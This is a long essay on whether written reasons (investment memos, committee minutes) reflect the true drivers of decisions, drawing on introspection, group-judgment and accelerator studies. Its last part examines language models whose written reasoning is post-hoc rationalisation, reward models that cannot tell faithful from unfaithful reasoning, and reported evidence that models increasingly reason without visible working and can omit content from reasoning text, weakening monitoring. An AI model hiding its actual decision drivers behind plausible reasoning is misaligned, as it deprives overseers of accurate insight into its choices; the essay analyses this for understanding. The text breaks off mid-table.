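The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect score just by naming it. The third row is a check on whether people scored well merely by knowing what they had ignored. The figures in both rows are lower than those in the first row but still well above zero.

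The comparison with observers bears on Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their choices no better than a stranger could. Each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accurately estimating that person's weights. The participants reported their own weights more accurately, even without a bonus. Observers who resembled their participant in age, race and other characteristics were no more accurate than the rest, which counts against the idea that participants were just applying knowledge about people like them that similar observers would share.

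Participants may still have relied on things they knew about themselves, such as hating small homes, rather than observing their own thinking directly. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything but don't rule it out. The distinction hardly matters to a fund, because an accurate account is equally useful however the sponsor arrived at it.

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean forecast was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

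People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Some had weighed them all, some had used only one, and some had just noted which option was better on each. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their method entirely correctly, about two to three times the rate expected from guessing. The specialists had forecast 36% for the home studies, which was almost exactly right. So a person may know that the kitchen and the traffic mattered without knowing how she combined them, and the same could be true of a sponsor considering debt and earnings.

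Accuracy also varied greatly between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that would predict it, including reasoning ability, experience with similar choices and how much insight people said they had into themselves, but no trait predicted it reliably. A fund would therefore have to test each partner to find the most self-aware ones, rather than ask them or assume that the cleverest partners are the most self-aware.

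### People who don't weigh everything

Morris and colleagues also argue that the studies behind the pessimistic view, from the 1970s and 1980s, wrongly assumed that everyone decides by weighting each factor and adding up the results. Only 40% of the people in their own studies did that. The others took some kind of short cut.

An honest account can look false if a researcher wrongly assumes that an investor gives some factors more weight than others. Suppose Aisha, another partner at Ben's fund, treats team, market and traction as equally important. Asked to divide 100 points among them, she gives them 35, 33 and 32. The researcher assumes that the weights must differ and estimates them from a small number of decisions, getting 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39 because of chance variation. The correlation between Aisha's stated weights and these estimates is about −0.97, so she appears to have her reasons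 almost exactly backwards, although she has described her rule very well. If the researcher had allowed for equal weights, her account would have matched.

Morris and colleagues avoided this by fitting several decision rules to each person's choices and checking which worked best. They also used many more choices. Their simulations showed that they needed about 100 to estimate one person's weights and method accurately, although they had nine attributes, more than twice as many as Mitchell and Shepherd. With too few decisions per person, errors in the fitted weights will tend to look like errors in people's accounts.

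Morris and colleagues criticise studies from an earlier period, but their objection may also apply to Zacharakis and Meyer, who likewise relied on a regression for each person. It is less of a problem for Murnieks and colleagues, because their factors had only two levels each and their equations explained 85% of the variation in an average investor's ratings.

However, the shortcuts also made the task easier for many of Morris and colleagues' participants, since someone who always rents the largest home has a simple rule to report. Venture capitalists probably use several factors, so the film study, where only 15% of people relied on a single attribute, may be a better guide to them. The correlation in that study was 0.57, which is higher than the specialists expected for homes but low enough that a person could be badly wrong about one or two important factors.

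### From the experiments to the memo

If people recognize the factors that researchers list for them but miss the others, that would explain why Morris and colleagues are so much more optimistic than Nisbett and Wilson, who looked for influences that no participant had reason to think about, such as the position of a pair of stockings. It wouldn't explain the poor results for venture capitalists and chief executives, because those experiments also gave people the factors openly. Better candidates are too few decisions, the wrong decision rule, more complicated information and long practice, but nobody has separated their effects.

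Whether the factors are listed matters more for applying these results to a memo. The table contained everything that could affect a choice between two homes, and the questions afterwards covered the same nine attributes, so there was no equivalent of Ben's old school for people to leave out. Morris and colleagues think that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't set out so explicitly, and a partner usually learns of a founder's school from a line in a CV or a remark in conversation.

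The delay before reporting also differs. Morris and colleagues' participants described their choices right after making 100 of them, whereas a sponsor may write her memo months after she first became interested in a company.

The audience also matters. A participant who admitted to caring only about the kitchen lost nothing. Ben could lose his colleagues' respect, and perhaps the vote, if he wrote that he liked the founder because they went to the same school. Morris and colleagues found that people *can* often report their weights, but that doesn't mean a sponsor will do so when she is responsible for the deal. They warn that in decisions about other people, someone may prefer not to know about a social bias, or may know and keep quiet.

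Most of these experiments also had nothing real at stake. *Accounting information and analyst stock recommendation decisions* (Breton and Taffler, 2001) criticizes research on security analysts, including a 1987 experiment by Mear and Firth, for using methods that lack the context and incentives of real work. A partner might weigh the team heavily when rating invented companies, but care mostly about whether a well-known firm is also investing when she invests $10 million of the fund's money. Her account of how she rated the invented companies could be accurate and still be a poor description of how she invests.

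Stakes could also make people more accurate. Morris and colleagues note that people may give less attention to unimportant choices, and a partner who lies awake over a deal has probably noticed some of what bothers her about it. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger, because the only real consequence in any of them was a film trailer.

A fund could study this by having its own partners judge realistic company files that mention the founder's school only in passing. Some partners would explain their decisions the same evening, and others two months later. Within each group, half would answer anonymously and half would know that the investment committee would read their answers.

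If the partners left out the school only when the committee would read their answers, they knew it had influenced them and were hiding it. If their answers were accurate that evening but not two months later, the delay caused the errors. If they left out the school even when they answered promptly and anonymously, they probably didn't know it had affected them.

With real deals, the fund can hide where a founder went to school, even though it can't change it. An assistant could remove the school from a random half of the pitch decks before a partner sees them. If founders from the partner's old school got more first meetings only when their decks named it, the school would have influenced those decisions, whatever reasons the partner gave.

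## Does a committee have one reason that a memo could report?

Even if every partner could say exactly what moved her, a memo could still misreport the committee's decision, because partners can agree on a deal for different reasons. Suppose Maria, Ben and Aisha make up the investment committee for a seed deal, an investment in a very young company. Each of them backs any company that is outstanding in at least one respect. They vote like this:

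| | Outstanding technology? | Outstanding market? | Outstanding founder? | Invest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aisha | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three partners vote to invest, but two of the three reject each reason. If Maria gives the technology as the committee's reason, she describes her own vote correctly but contradicts both her colleagues. If she lists all three strengths, she makes the company sound strong in all three areas, which no partner believes. To be accurate, she would have to write that each partner saw one outstanding strength and that they disagreed about which. She can't write that before the vote, because she doesn't yet know how her colleagues will reason, and afterwards she has little incentive to.

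### Voting on the reasons

The committee could try to settle its reasons as well as its decision, but the reasons a majority accepts may conflict with the decision a majority votes for. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. Every point therefore has majority support, but all three employees vote against giving up the pay rise. List and Pettit add that the same problem can arise when one good reason is enough, as it is for Maria's committee.

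Replacing majority voting with a cleverer method doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved this for any method that meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that members might hold, as long as each member's own views are logical.
- It ignores who holds which view.
- It treats every question in the same way, and settles each one only by members' views on that question.

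No such method can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything they imply. The proof for three people is short. Suppose Maria believes that the technology works and that the market is large. Ben believes that the technology works but the market isn't large, and Aisha believes that the market is large but the technology doesn't work. Three claims now have two supporters each: "the technology works", "the market is large" and "they are not both true". Since the method ignores who holds which view and treats all questions alike, it must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the committee contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the committee must hold that both of the first two claims are true, because it has rejected the third. It must then accept that the technology works, which it has also rejected.

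A committee can avoid this problem by dropping one of these demands. It can treat one person's judgments as everyone's, which is roughly what happens when a sponsor writes "the committee believes". Or it can adopt only reasons that nearly everyone accepts, but then Maria's committee would have no reason for its unanimous decision.

The committee can also vote on the reasons and let the decision follow from them. The memo would then give the committee's actual reasons, but the committee might make investments that nobody wants. Suppose the fund invests in any company that meets three of five criteria. Maria thinks a company meets the criteria for team and market, Ben market and margins, and Aisha team and margins. Each of them would turn it down because they think it meets only two criteria. But team, market and margins each get two votes out of three, so the committee invests.

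Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, proved that this risk is hard to avoid. Suppose there are four or more criteria, and a decision requires meeting some minimum number of them, more than one but fewer than all. Any method that settles each criterion separately will overturn a unanimous decision for some combination of members' views, unless one person decides everything. Nehring thinks overruling everyone is hard to defend when members decide in their own interest, but more acceptable when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. Partners investing their own money seem closer to the first case, and the trustees of a pension fund closer to the second.

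So it makes sense for committees to vote only on the deal. But the committee then has no official view of the reasons for its decision, and whoever writes the reasons down has to supply that view.

List and Pettit's theorem covers yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence, and it doesn't show how often majority voting leads real committees to inconsistent answers. List and Pettit also show that majority voting gives consistent answers if the partners can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. With an odd number of partners, those answers match the middle partner's, and a memo could fairly report her reasons as the committee's.

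### Whose reasons count under each voting rule

The reasons that drove a decision also depend on how many votes it needed. If even Maria had thought the technology was ordinary, she would have voted no. Whether her vote would have stopped the deal depends on the voting rule.

| Voting rule | Votes needed out of three | What would have stopped the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Three | The loss of any one of the three reasons |
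| Majority | Two | The loss of any two |
| Champion rule | One | The loss of all three |

Under unanimity, all three reasons were drivers. Under a majority rule, no single reason was a driver, because the deal would have passed two to one without it. Each reason is even less necessary under the champion rule, where one strong supporter can approve an investment. The partners' beliefs are the same in all three rows, so nobody could work out the drivers from a memo without knowing the rule.

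Large venture firms change their voting rule as start-ups mature. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 35 of these firms in the United States. For seed deals, 60% used the champion rule, under which one enthusiastic partner can approve an investment, and another 30% used a version that lets colleagues veto the champion. In practice, one enthusiastic partner was enough at 90% of the firms, which suggests that vetoes are rare. Only 20% used the champion rule at the next stage, and fewer did for mature start-ups, where most firms required a majority or unanimous vote.

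Malenko and colleagues explain this with a model in which each partner can judge a different part of a company's value. Because a few start-ups produce most of the returns, a spectacular company is more likely to have one extraordinary strength and several ordinary qualities than to be very good at everything. Most partners will therefore see something ordinary, and a majority vote will tend to reject the company. In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of making at least one investment that returns at least ten times its cost was 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity.

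A memo on a seed deal may therefore be a better record of the decision than a memo on a later-stage deal. If Maria's support was enough to approve the deal, the memo only has to report her reasons correctly. When everyone has to agree, the decisive reason may be whatever satisfied the most reluctant partner, and the sponsor may never learn what it was. The committees in the survey had 10.4 members on average, so the sponsor was usually one of about ten people deciding.

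The champion rule also makes it easier for a sponsor to hide her reasons. Malenko and colleagues warn that the rule works badly when partners gain privately from pet projects. A partner who wants a deal to help her own reputation needs no one else's support, and her memo will presumably discuss the company and leave out that motive.

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, compared two rules for combining judges' scores, using the internal records of an American accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and training. The accelerator chose companies by their average score. Fitzgerald and Ray compared 48 start-ups admitted under this rule with 63 that would have replaced them if the highest single score had decided. The start-ups chosen by average score were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business, but their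 later valuations were about a third lower.

The companies that got in also received the accelerator's money and training, which could explain their better survival rate. This can't easily explain the lower valuations, which makes that result more interesting, but that result is based on only 79 companies and is weakly significant.

### What only one partner knows

Ben may have answered "no" on the technology because he lacks information that Maria has, perhaps from an engineer he has never met. If she shared it, he might agree with her, and the committee would then have a common reason.

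Groups are often bad at sharing information that only some members have. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups picked the strongest candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's good points, most groups picked someone else, although the group together still had all the information.

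Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each of three partners has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one partner knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all three know comes up unless all three fail to mention it, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If there were ten partners and all of them knew it, the chance would be about 97%.

*Investment Committees* (Scherer, 2026), a monograph for investment professionals, cites a review that found the same pattern, in which groups discuss widely shared information far more than information only one member has. The review also found that high-status members tend to dominate and that groups drift towards a majority once it becomes visible.

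A memo probably adds to the imbalance, because everyone reads it and its contents become shared information. Suppose Aisha once worked with the founder and saw him rescue a failing project. She votes for the deal for that reason but doesn't mention it, and the meeting spends forty minutes on the memo's market figures. Anyone who later reads the memo and the minutes will conclude that the market figures were what mattered, which is true of the discussion but not of Aisha's vote.

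### 18,582 scores at one accelerator

The accelerator's records are the most detailed evidence of how individual judgments change when investors meet. They cover 18,582 scores from 24 judges over ten rounds of applications between 2017 and 2019. The firm typically invested $150,000 to $200,000 in each company it accepted.

Judges first scored the written applications from 0 to 100. The firm made them work from home and told them not to discuss the applicants. Each judge scored about 200 applications in two days. The start-ups with the highest average scores had a 30-minute interview with all available staff, who then discussed the company and submitted new scores separately. The best of those came back for a 45-minute interview, followed by another discussion and a final score, which alone decided who got in.

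The judges disagreed a lot when working alone. Scores for the same start-up had a standard deviation of 17 points, and the median score was 53. If the firm had judged each applicant by its lowest score, almost half of the 120 companies it backed might never have reached an interview.

Judges disagreed partly because some of them shared traits with the founders. Fitzgerald and Ray compared judges who had scored the same start-up, adjusting for some judges being more generous. The table shows how many extra points a judge gave when they shared a trait with at least one founder.

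| Shared trait | Scoring alone | After the first group interview | After the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| University | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Former employer | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Judges scoring alone gave 8% to 11% higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. Ben's soft spot for founders from his old school therefore resembles a bias found in real judges, although having a working prototype or paying users mattered at least four times as much. The effects were concentrated among start-ups with no revenue and those with first-time founders, where judges had less information.

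None of the effects after the group interviews is statistically significant, but there were far fewer scores at these stages, so the estimates are too rough to show that the effects were zero. For ethnicity after the first interview, the estimate is two points with a margin of error of about eight, so the original five-point effect could have remained unchanged.

Fitzgerald and Ray have better evidence of change from judges who scored the same start-up twice, first alone and then after the first interview. Among judges who did not share a gender, ethnicity or university with the founders, those who had scored a start-up ten points higher when alone scored it about 2.2 points higher after the interview. Among judges who shared one of these traits with a founder, the figure was only about 1.5 or 1.6, so their early scores carried over less, and the difference is statistically significant.

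The judges could also write comments to explain their scores. Fitzgerald and Ray called a judge "affiliated" if the judge shared any of the four traits with any founder. Working alone, affiliated judges were 17 percentage points less likely than the others to explain their score. Their comments were shorter, and the share devoted to the founding team was about 25 percentage points higher. In comments written after the second interview, affiliated judges didn't differ significantly from the others on any of these measures.

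The figure for comments about the team is less certain than the rest because the analysis includes all 13,518 solo scores, and Fitzgerald and Ray don't explain how they counted those with no comment. Their abstract mentions recordings of the interviews, which could have shown what judges asked the founders, but the paper reports no results from them.

### Did discussion change the drivers or only the wording?

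Fitzgerald and Ray argue that social pressure makes judges focus on the business instead of the founders' backgrounds. But judges under pressure might either stop favouring founders who resemble them, or keep favouring those founders and learn to write about revenue.

Discussion seems to have changed what drove the judges' scores. If judges had only improved their explanations, affiliated judges should still have given higher scores, and their earlier enthusiasm should have carried over into their later scores as much as other judges' did. Judges submitted their scores separately, so one who still liked a founder could have kept the score high without arguing about it. Discussion has changed choices in other settings as well. MBA students, for example, picked more of the admired companies in groups than they had alone.

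However, the solo stage always came first, when judges had less information. In the interviews, they saw the founders present and answer questions. The solo effect was already close to zero for start-ups with revenue, so learning more about a company may remove it even without input from colleagues. The applicants also differed, because only those with high average scores reached an interview.

The accelerator's later results don't settle the question either. Fitzgerald and Ray compared 94 start-ups that got in on their final scores, given after group discussion, with 88 that would have got in on the judges' solo scores. The first group was 14 percentage points less likely to go out of business, but again, only that group had received the accelerator's money and training.

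The accelerator could have separated the effects of the interview and the discussion by asking for another private score between them. The interview was responsible if affiliated judges had already lowered their scores by then, and the discussion was if they lowered them only afterwards. Skipping the discussion for a random half of the start-ups would have been a stronger test.

Even if discussion removed the bias, it came too late for some applicants, because the solo scores had already decided who got an interview. With nine judges, five extra points from one judge raise the average by only about half a point, but that can matter near the cut-off, and several judges may share a trait with the same founder. A memo written after the final interview could describe the last vote perfectly and still leave out why one start-up got an interview and another didn't.

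### Minutes and transcripts

Few investment committees keep a full record of what members say, so the best comparison between an official account and the actual discussion comes from central banking. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes minutes of its meetings and, five years later, full transcripts.

Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull (2019), in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose*, compared the minutes of committee meetings with the transcripts. They point out that minutes are necessarily shortened and edited, and may omit information that would help predict later decisions. They used software to measure how strongly the committee and its chair favoured higher interest rates, and how much members agreed. The transcripts were more informative than the minutes, and greater agreement typically came before a rise in rates.

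Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023) estimated that investors could have forecast interest rates much better, mostly when rates were falling, if they had been able to read the transcripts and other internal papers immediately. During the 2001 and 2008 recessions, they could have predicted up to 1.25 percentage points of additional cuts six months ahead. The internal papers include staff briefings, so not all of the extra information came from the discussion.

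On the other hand, Aromí and Heymann found that the minutes closely reproduce the tone of the meetings, despite some discrepancies. The findings are compatible, because minutes can convey a committee's general mood without showing how many members shared it. An investment committee's minutes could likewise accurately record that the partners were positive about a deal without showing that each of them liked something different about it.

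The Fed's minutes are also probably much fuller than most funds'. Scherer describes investment committee meetings where members share opinions, the chief investment officer sums up and the minutes record "robust discussion". Afterwards, every member can claim that the outcome was close to their own view. Minutes like these would not show what drove a decision. Scherer's account is based on experience of running such committees, not on a sample of them.

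People talk differently when they know that others will read what they say, so recording every word may not solve the problem. The Fed agreed to publish its transcripts in 1993, under pressure from Congress. *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since found members more reluctant to dissent, but also better prepared. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) is more reassuring. It reports that publication probably changed how members talked to each other but did no lasting harm to how much they deliberated. Still, a fund that records meetings to learn about its partners' doubts risks discouraging them from voicing any.

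### Records that would show more

An easier solution is for each partner to send a score and a main reason to a non-voter before the meeting. The accelerator already collected its scores through an administrator. Scherer also recommends independent assessments before any discussion. If the partners score the company again afterwards, the fund can see who changed their mind. In this invented example, a deal needs at least 60 points from every partner.

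| | Score before | Main reason before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | 80 | The technology is outstanding | 80 |
| Ben | 45 | The market looks too small | 70 |
| Aisha | 65 | The founder is outstanding | 65 |

Maria's memo is about the technology, but the deal passed because Ben changed his mind. Suppose the notes show that, during the meeting, Aisha described a call with a hospital chain that wanted to buy the product. That call probably influenced the decision, and Maria couldn't have put it in her memo because she hadn't heard about it.

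Ben may also have given way because Maria is the senior partner. The fund could ask him privately what changed his mind, though he might not know. His scores over many deals would be better evidence. If they rise after discussion whenever Maria sponsors the deal, whatever the company is like, he is probably deferring to her. With enough deals, the fund could also use policy capturing to compare how much weight each partner gives each factor before and after the meeting.

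The fund should record reservations as well as votes against. A vote count doesn't distinguish a partner who loves a deal from one who privately doubts it but lets a colleague go ahead, as partners at NextView can. A dissent with a reason is especially useful because it shows which of the memo's claims a committee member rejected.

Separate scores are better evidence of what each partner thinks, though not necessarily better judgments. The accelerator's solo scores were the ones clearly affected by traits a judge shared with a founder, so they are useful for studying the firm's decisions because they reveal an influence that the later scores and comments may obscure. Judges who shared a trait with a founder were also the most likely to leave the comment blank, so a fund should require at least a sentence from everyone.

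What partners read before they score also matters. The accelerator's judges worked from the start-up's own application, whereas investment committees usually start from the sponsor's memo. If Ben and Aisha have read Maria's case for the technology, their scores are not independent of hers, even if they never speak to her. A fund could have them score the company's own materials before they read the memo, then score again afterwards to show how much the memo changed their minds.

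## What a reward for written reasons teaches a model

Suppose Maria's fund wants a language model that reads a company's file, recommends whether to invest and writes the memo. The fund has years of old memos and decisions to train it on. It could train the model to imitate the memos, train it on newly generated reasons for the old decisions, or let it write its own reasons and score them. With all three methods, the stated reasons can differ from the real ones, but the cause is different for each method.

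### Three uses of written reasons

To train by imitation, the fund shows the model a company's file and adjusts the model until it predicts the sponsor's memo. If a rival's deadline drove a deal but Maria gave customer turnover as the reason in her memo, the model learns to write about turnover when given a similar company's file. It can't learn about the deadline, because the deadline isn't in the memo.

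Even an accurate memo explains only Maria's decision. A model that has learned to write like her may reach its own recommendation for other reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a developer trains a text generator on human explanations and attaches it to a model that makes decisions. The paper distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Training on human explanations mainly makes the generated explanations plausible and doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

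In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) test how well models reason like real investors. Their test contains 201,247 investment theses from 151 people. Commentators supplied about 1,333 theses each on average and fund managers 2.5, so nearly all the reasons come from people addressing an audience. In the main task, a model receives recent events and an investor's profile, then writes a thesis and a decision. Another model judges whether the thesis fits the events and is logically plausible, and the overall score also counts profits. Leading models averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for reasoning. A better score would show that a model can write a sensible thesis in the investor's style, but not why the investor or the model made their decisions.

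A fund that has recorded its decisions but not its reasons can use a model to write the reasons afterwards. It gives the model the case and the decision, asks for reasoning that leads from one to the other, and trains a second model on the result. This resembles the step in Cushman's account of rationalisation where a person works out which beliefs would have made an action sensible. The fund may have had excellent reasons for the original decision, but the generated text is a guess at them.

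With scoring, the fund doesn't need old memos, because the model writes its own reasons and decision. A reward model scores that text without access to how the model reached its decision. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a "faithfulness bias" in such rewards and relates it to the better-known bias towards long answers. In both cases, training raises a score that is only a substitute for good reasoning.

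### Why reasoning and rationalising can earn the same reward

Call the case x, the written text z and the decision y. The reward is a number that depends on these three things, r(x, z, y). Now compare two models:

- The analytical model works through the case in writing and bases its decision on the result: x → z → y.
- The shortcut model picks a decision by some simple rule and then writes a justification: x → y → z.

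If they produce the same text and the same decision, they earn the same reward, because r(x, z, y) is the same number for both. Over many cases, a model's average reward is

average reward = Σ P(x) × P(z, y | x) × r(x, z, y),

where the sum runs over all cases, texts and decisions. The model's inner workings affect this only through P(z, y | x), the chance that it produces a given text and decision for a given case. Two models with the same chances earn the same average reward, however differently they work.

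A more capable reward model wouldn't change this, because its input lacks the information it needs. Adding the investment's eventual return wouldn't help either, because the return depends on the company and on what the fund did, not on how the model being trained chose.

The argument shows only that the reward doesn't favor the analytical model over the shortcut model. Training could still produce either one, and the result may depend on which is easier to learn. The argument also assumes that the shortcut model can write equally good text. If its rule picks a company with no customers and no product, its memo may be less convincing and earn less reward.

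In an invented example, one model analyses each deal carefully, and another takes a shortcut by investing whenever a certain famous fund is already investing. They make the same decision on 900 of 1,000 training deals. A model earns a point when its decision is right and its memo is well argued, and both models always write well-argued memos. If careful analysis defines the right decision, the analytical model earns 1,000 points and the shortcut model earns 900. Training therefore favours analysis, but only because of the 100 deals on which the models disagree.

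That advantage can disappear when a real committee's decisions are used as the right answers. Suppose that on 50 of the 100 disputed deals, the partners also followed the famous fund but didn't write that down. The analytical model gets those 50 wrong and the shortcut model gets them right, so both earn 950 points.

Then the famous fund starts backing almost every company in a fashionable industry. The shortcut now agrees with careful analysis on only 500 of the next 1,000 deals, no better than a coin toss. The shortcut model's memos still discuss the team, the market and the customer contracts, because the model can find something to say about those for nearly every company. If the memos had named the famous fund as the reason, the partners could have stopped relying on the model as soon as the fund changed its habits.

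### When the decision depends on the text

The best reply to this argument is that a model's text can be part of how it decides. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes input for the next, so writing a better analysis before the decision can lead to a better decision. Suppose a reward encourages the model to compare turnover figures with the company's list of paying customers. The model does so, finds that the company still counts clinics that have stopped paying, and recommends against the deal.

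Hard cases should strengthen this effect. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, a shortcut will give wrong answers and lose reward.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models have already settled on an answer before they start to write out their reasoning. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. For each model and task, they built a probe, a simple calculation meant to predict the model's final answer using only its internal activity just before the written reasoning began.

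The table shows averages over the five models. In the last column, 1 means the probe separated future yes answers from future no answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
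| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance on the two tasks where written reasoning barely helped. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, so the models probably worked out many of those answers while writing. Sport doesn't fit this pattern well, because reasoning helped almost as much there as on logical deduction, yet the probe still scored 0.91.

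A predictable answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, since the reasoning may have confirmed a good first guess. Cox and colleagues therefore also replaced the reasoning with dots, which changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. So written reasoning could determine the models' answers on that task even though they didn't need it.

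The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while they were writing. This often changed the answer, and sometimes the models invented facts to fit. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi changed its answer and wrote that he was a basketball player. Other times, models stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The push continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have affected some answers directly.

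These were older models with at most nine billion parameters, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues tried a model with that training, they could predict its answers to some extent but rarely change them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes related work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, who found that written reasoning had more influence when problems needed a lot of computation and when models were tuned for reasoning. Larger models without that tuning tended to bypass their written reasoning. These results support the reply, at least for hard problems.

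### Hard problems that no longer need visible reasoning

A problem that one model can solve only by reasoning in writing may not require written reasoning from the next model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release, partly to see how well people or other models can monitor them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one advanced model to check another's actions and reasoning text. The institute's December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

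One of the tests measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study with a wider range of tasks, estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

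This ability will probably keep growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. It also reports that reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling the content of its reasoning text.

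AISI tested that control by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted.

A model that can do maths that would take a student 40 minutes, without writing out its working, may also be able to form a view of a short company file before it writes anything, although deals differ from maths problems. It could still write a sensible analysis afterwards.

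A difficult task forces a model to rely on its written reasoning only if wrong decisions lower its reward. A guess at a competition math problem is almost always wrong, and a program can detect the error immediately. An investment committee mainly chooses between investing and declining, so a crude rule can often be right, and the fund may not know for years whether a decision was correct. A model can therefore take a shortcut on a difficult deal without losing reward.

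Even when a model needs to work through a problem in writing, its text may leave out what decided the answer. For example, it might need a page of calculations to value a company, and every step could affect the result. But it could have assumed 30% annual growth instead of 15% because a famous fund was investing, and then justified that figure by the size of the market.

### Reasons written backwards from the answer

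A trading model called Trading-R1 shows how a developer can build a whole system on reconstructed reasons. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, wanted a model that writes an investment thesis and then gives one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy. They had no supply of expert reasoning to train it on, and the commercial models they used gave recommendations without showing how they had reached them. So they reconstructed the reasoning:

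1. A commercial model received a day's data on a company, such as prices, news and accounts, and returned a recommendation.
2. A second model received the same data and the recommendation, and inferred the main steps that could have led there.
3. A small model explained how each type of data contributed to the decision.
4. A program joined the pieces into a continuous thesis.

Xiao and colleagues call the resulting theses plausible. The steps might match what the commercial model did, but the method has no way to check this.

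The theses also had to support a decision that agreed with what happened next. The researchers labelled each day using the share's returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted for the price's usual volatility, so the labels were the opposite of outcome-blind. The best 15% of results became "strong buy" and the worst 3% "strong sell". If a share rose because of an unexpected takeover bid, the model would still have to justify buying it the week before, using the accounts and news available then.

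After training the model to imitate these theses, Xiao and colleagues rewarded it for theses it wrote itself. The reward covered the structure of the thesis, whether its claims came with quotations and sources, and whether its recommendation matched the label. These are useful things to reward, but none of them depends on whether a quoted fact affected the recommendation.

In a three-month test on past data for six shares and funds, the finished model made between 2.4% and 8.1% on each. A version trained only to imitate the theses lost money on two of the six, one trained only with the rewards lost money on three, and the untrained model lost money on five. Training on invented reasons may well have improved the decisions, but the theses were paired with good decisions, and the researchers didn't test a version trained on the decisions alone. The test period was also too short to show much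 about investing skill.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how seeing the answer first affects the reasoning a model writes. They used general questions, not financial ones. In their view, the problem is that the model writing the reasoning knows the answer, but the model trained on it will have to reason without the answer. The trained model may learn to write confidently towards a conclusion without learning how to find one.

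Peng and colleagues measured the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways. The simplest counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. Another measures how much easier the answer is to predict with the reasoning than without it. The most revealing one compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view, and averages the difference over the whole text. If eight words are equally likely without the answer, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If seeing the answer narrows them to two equally likely words, the uncertainty falls to 1 bit, a difference of 2 bits.

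One remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The table shows the results, with each measure rescaled so that a higher score means more influence.

| Instruction to the model | Answer's words in the reasoning | Influence on the choice of each word | How far the reasoning predicts the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
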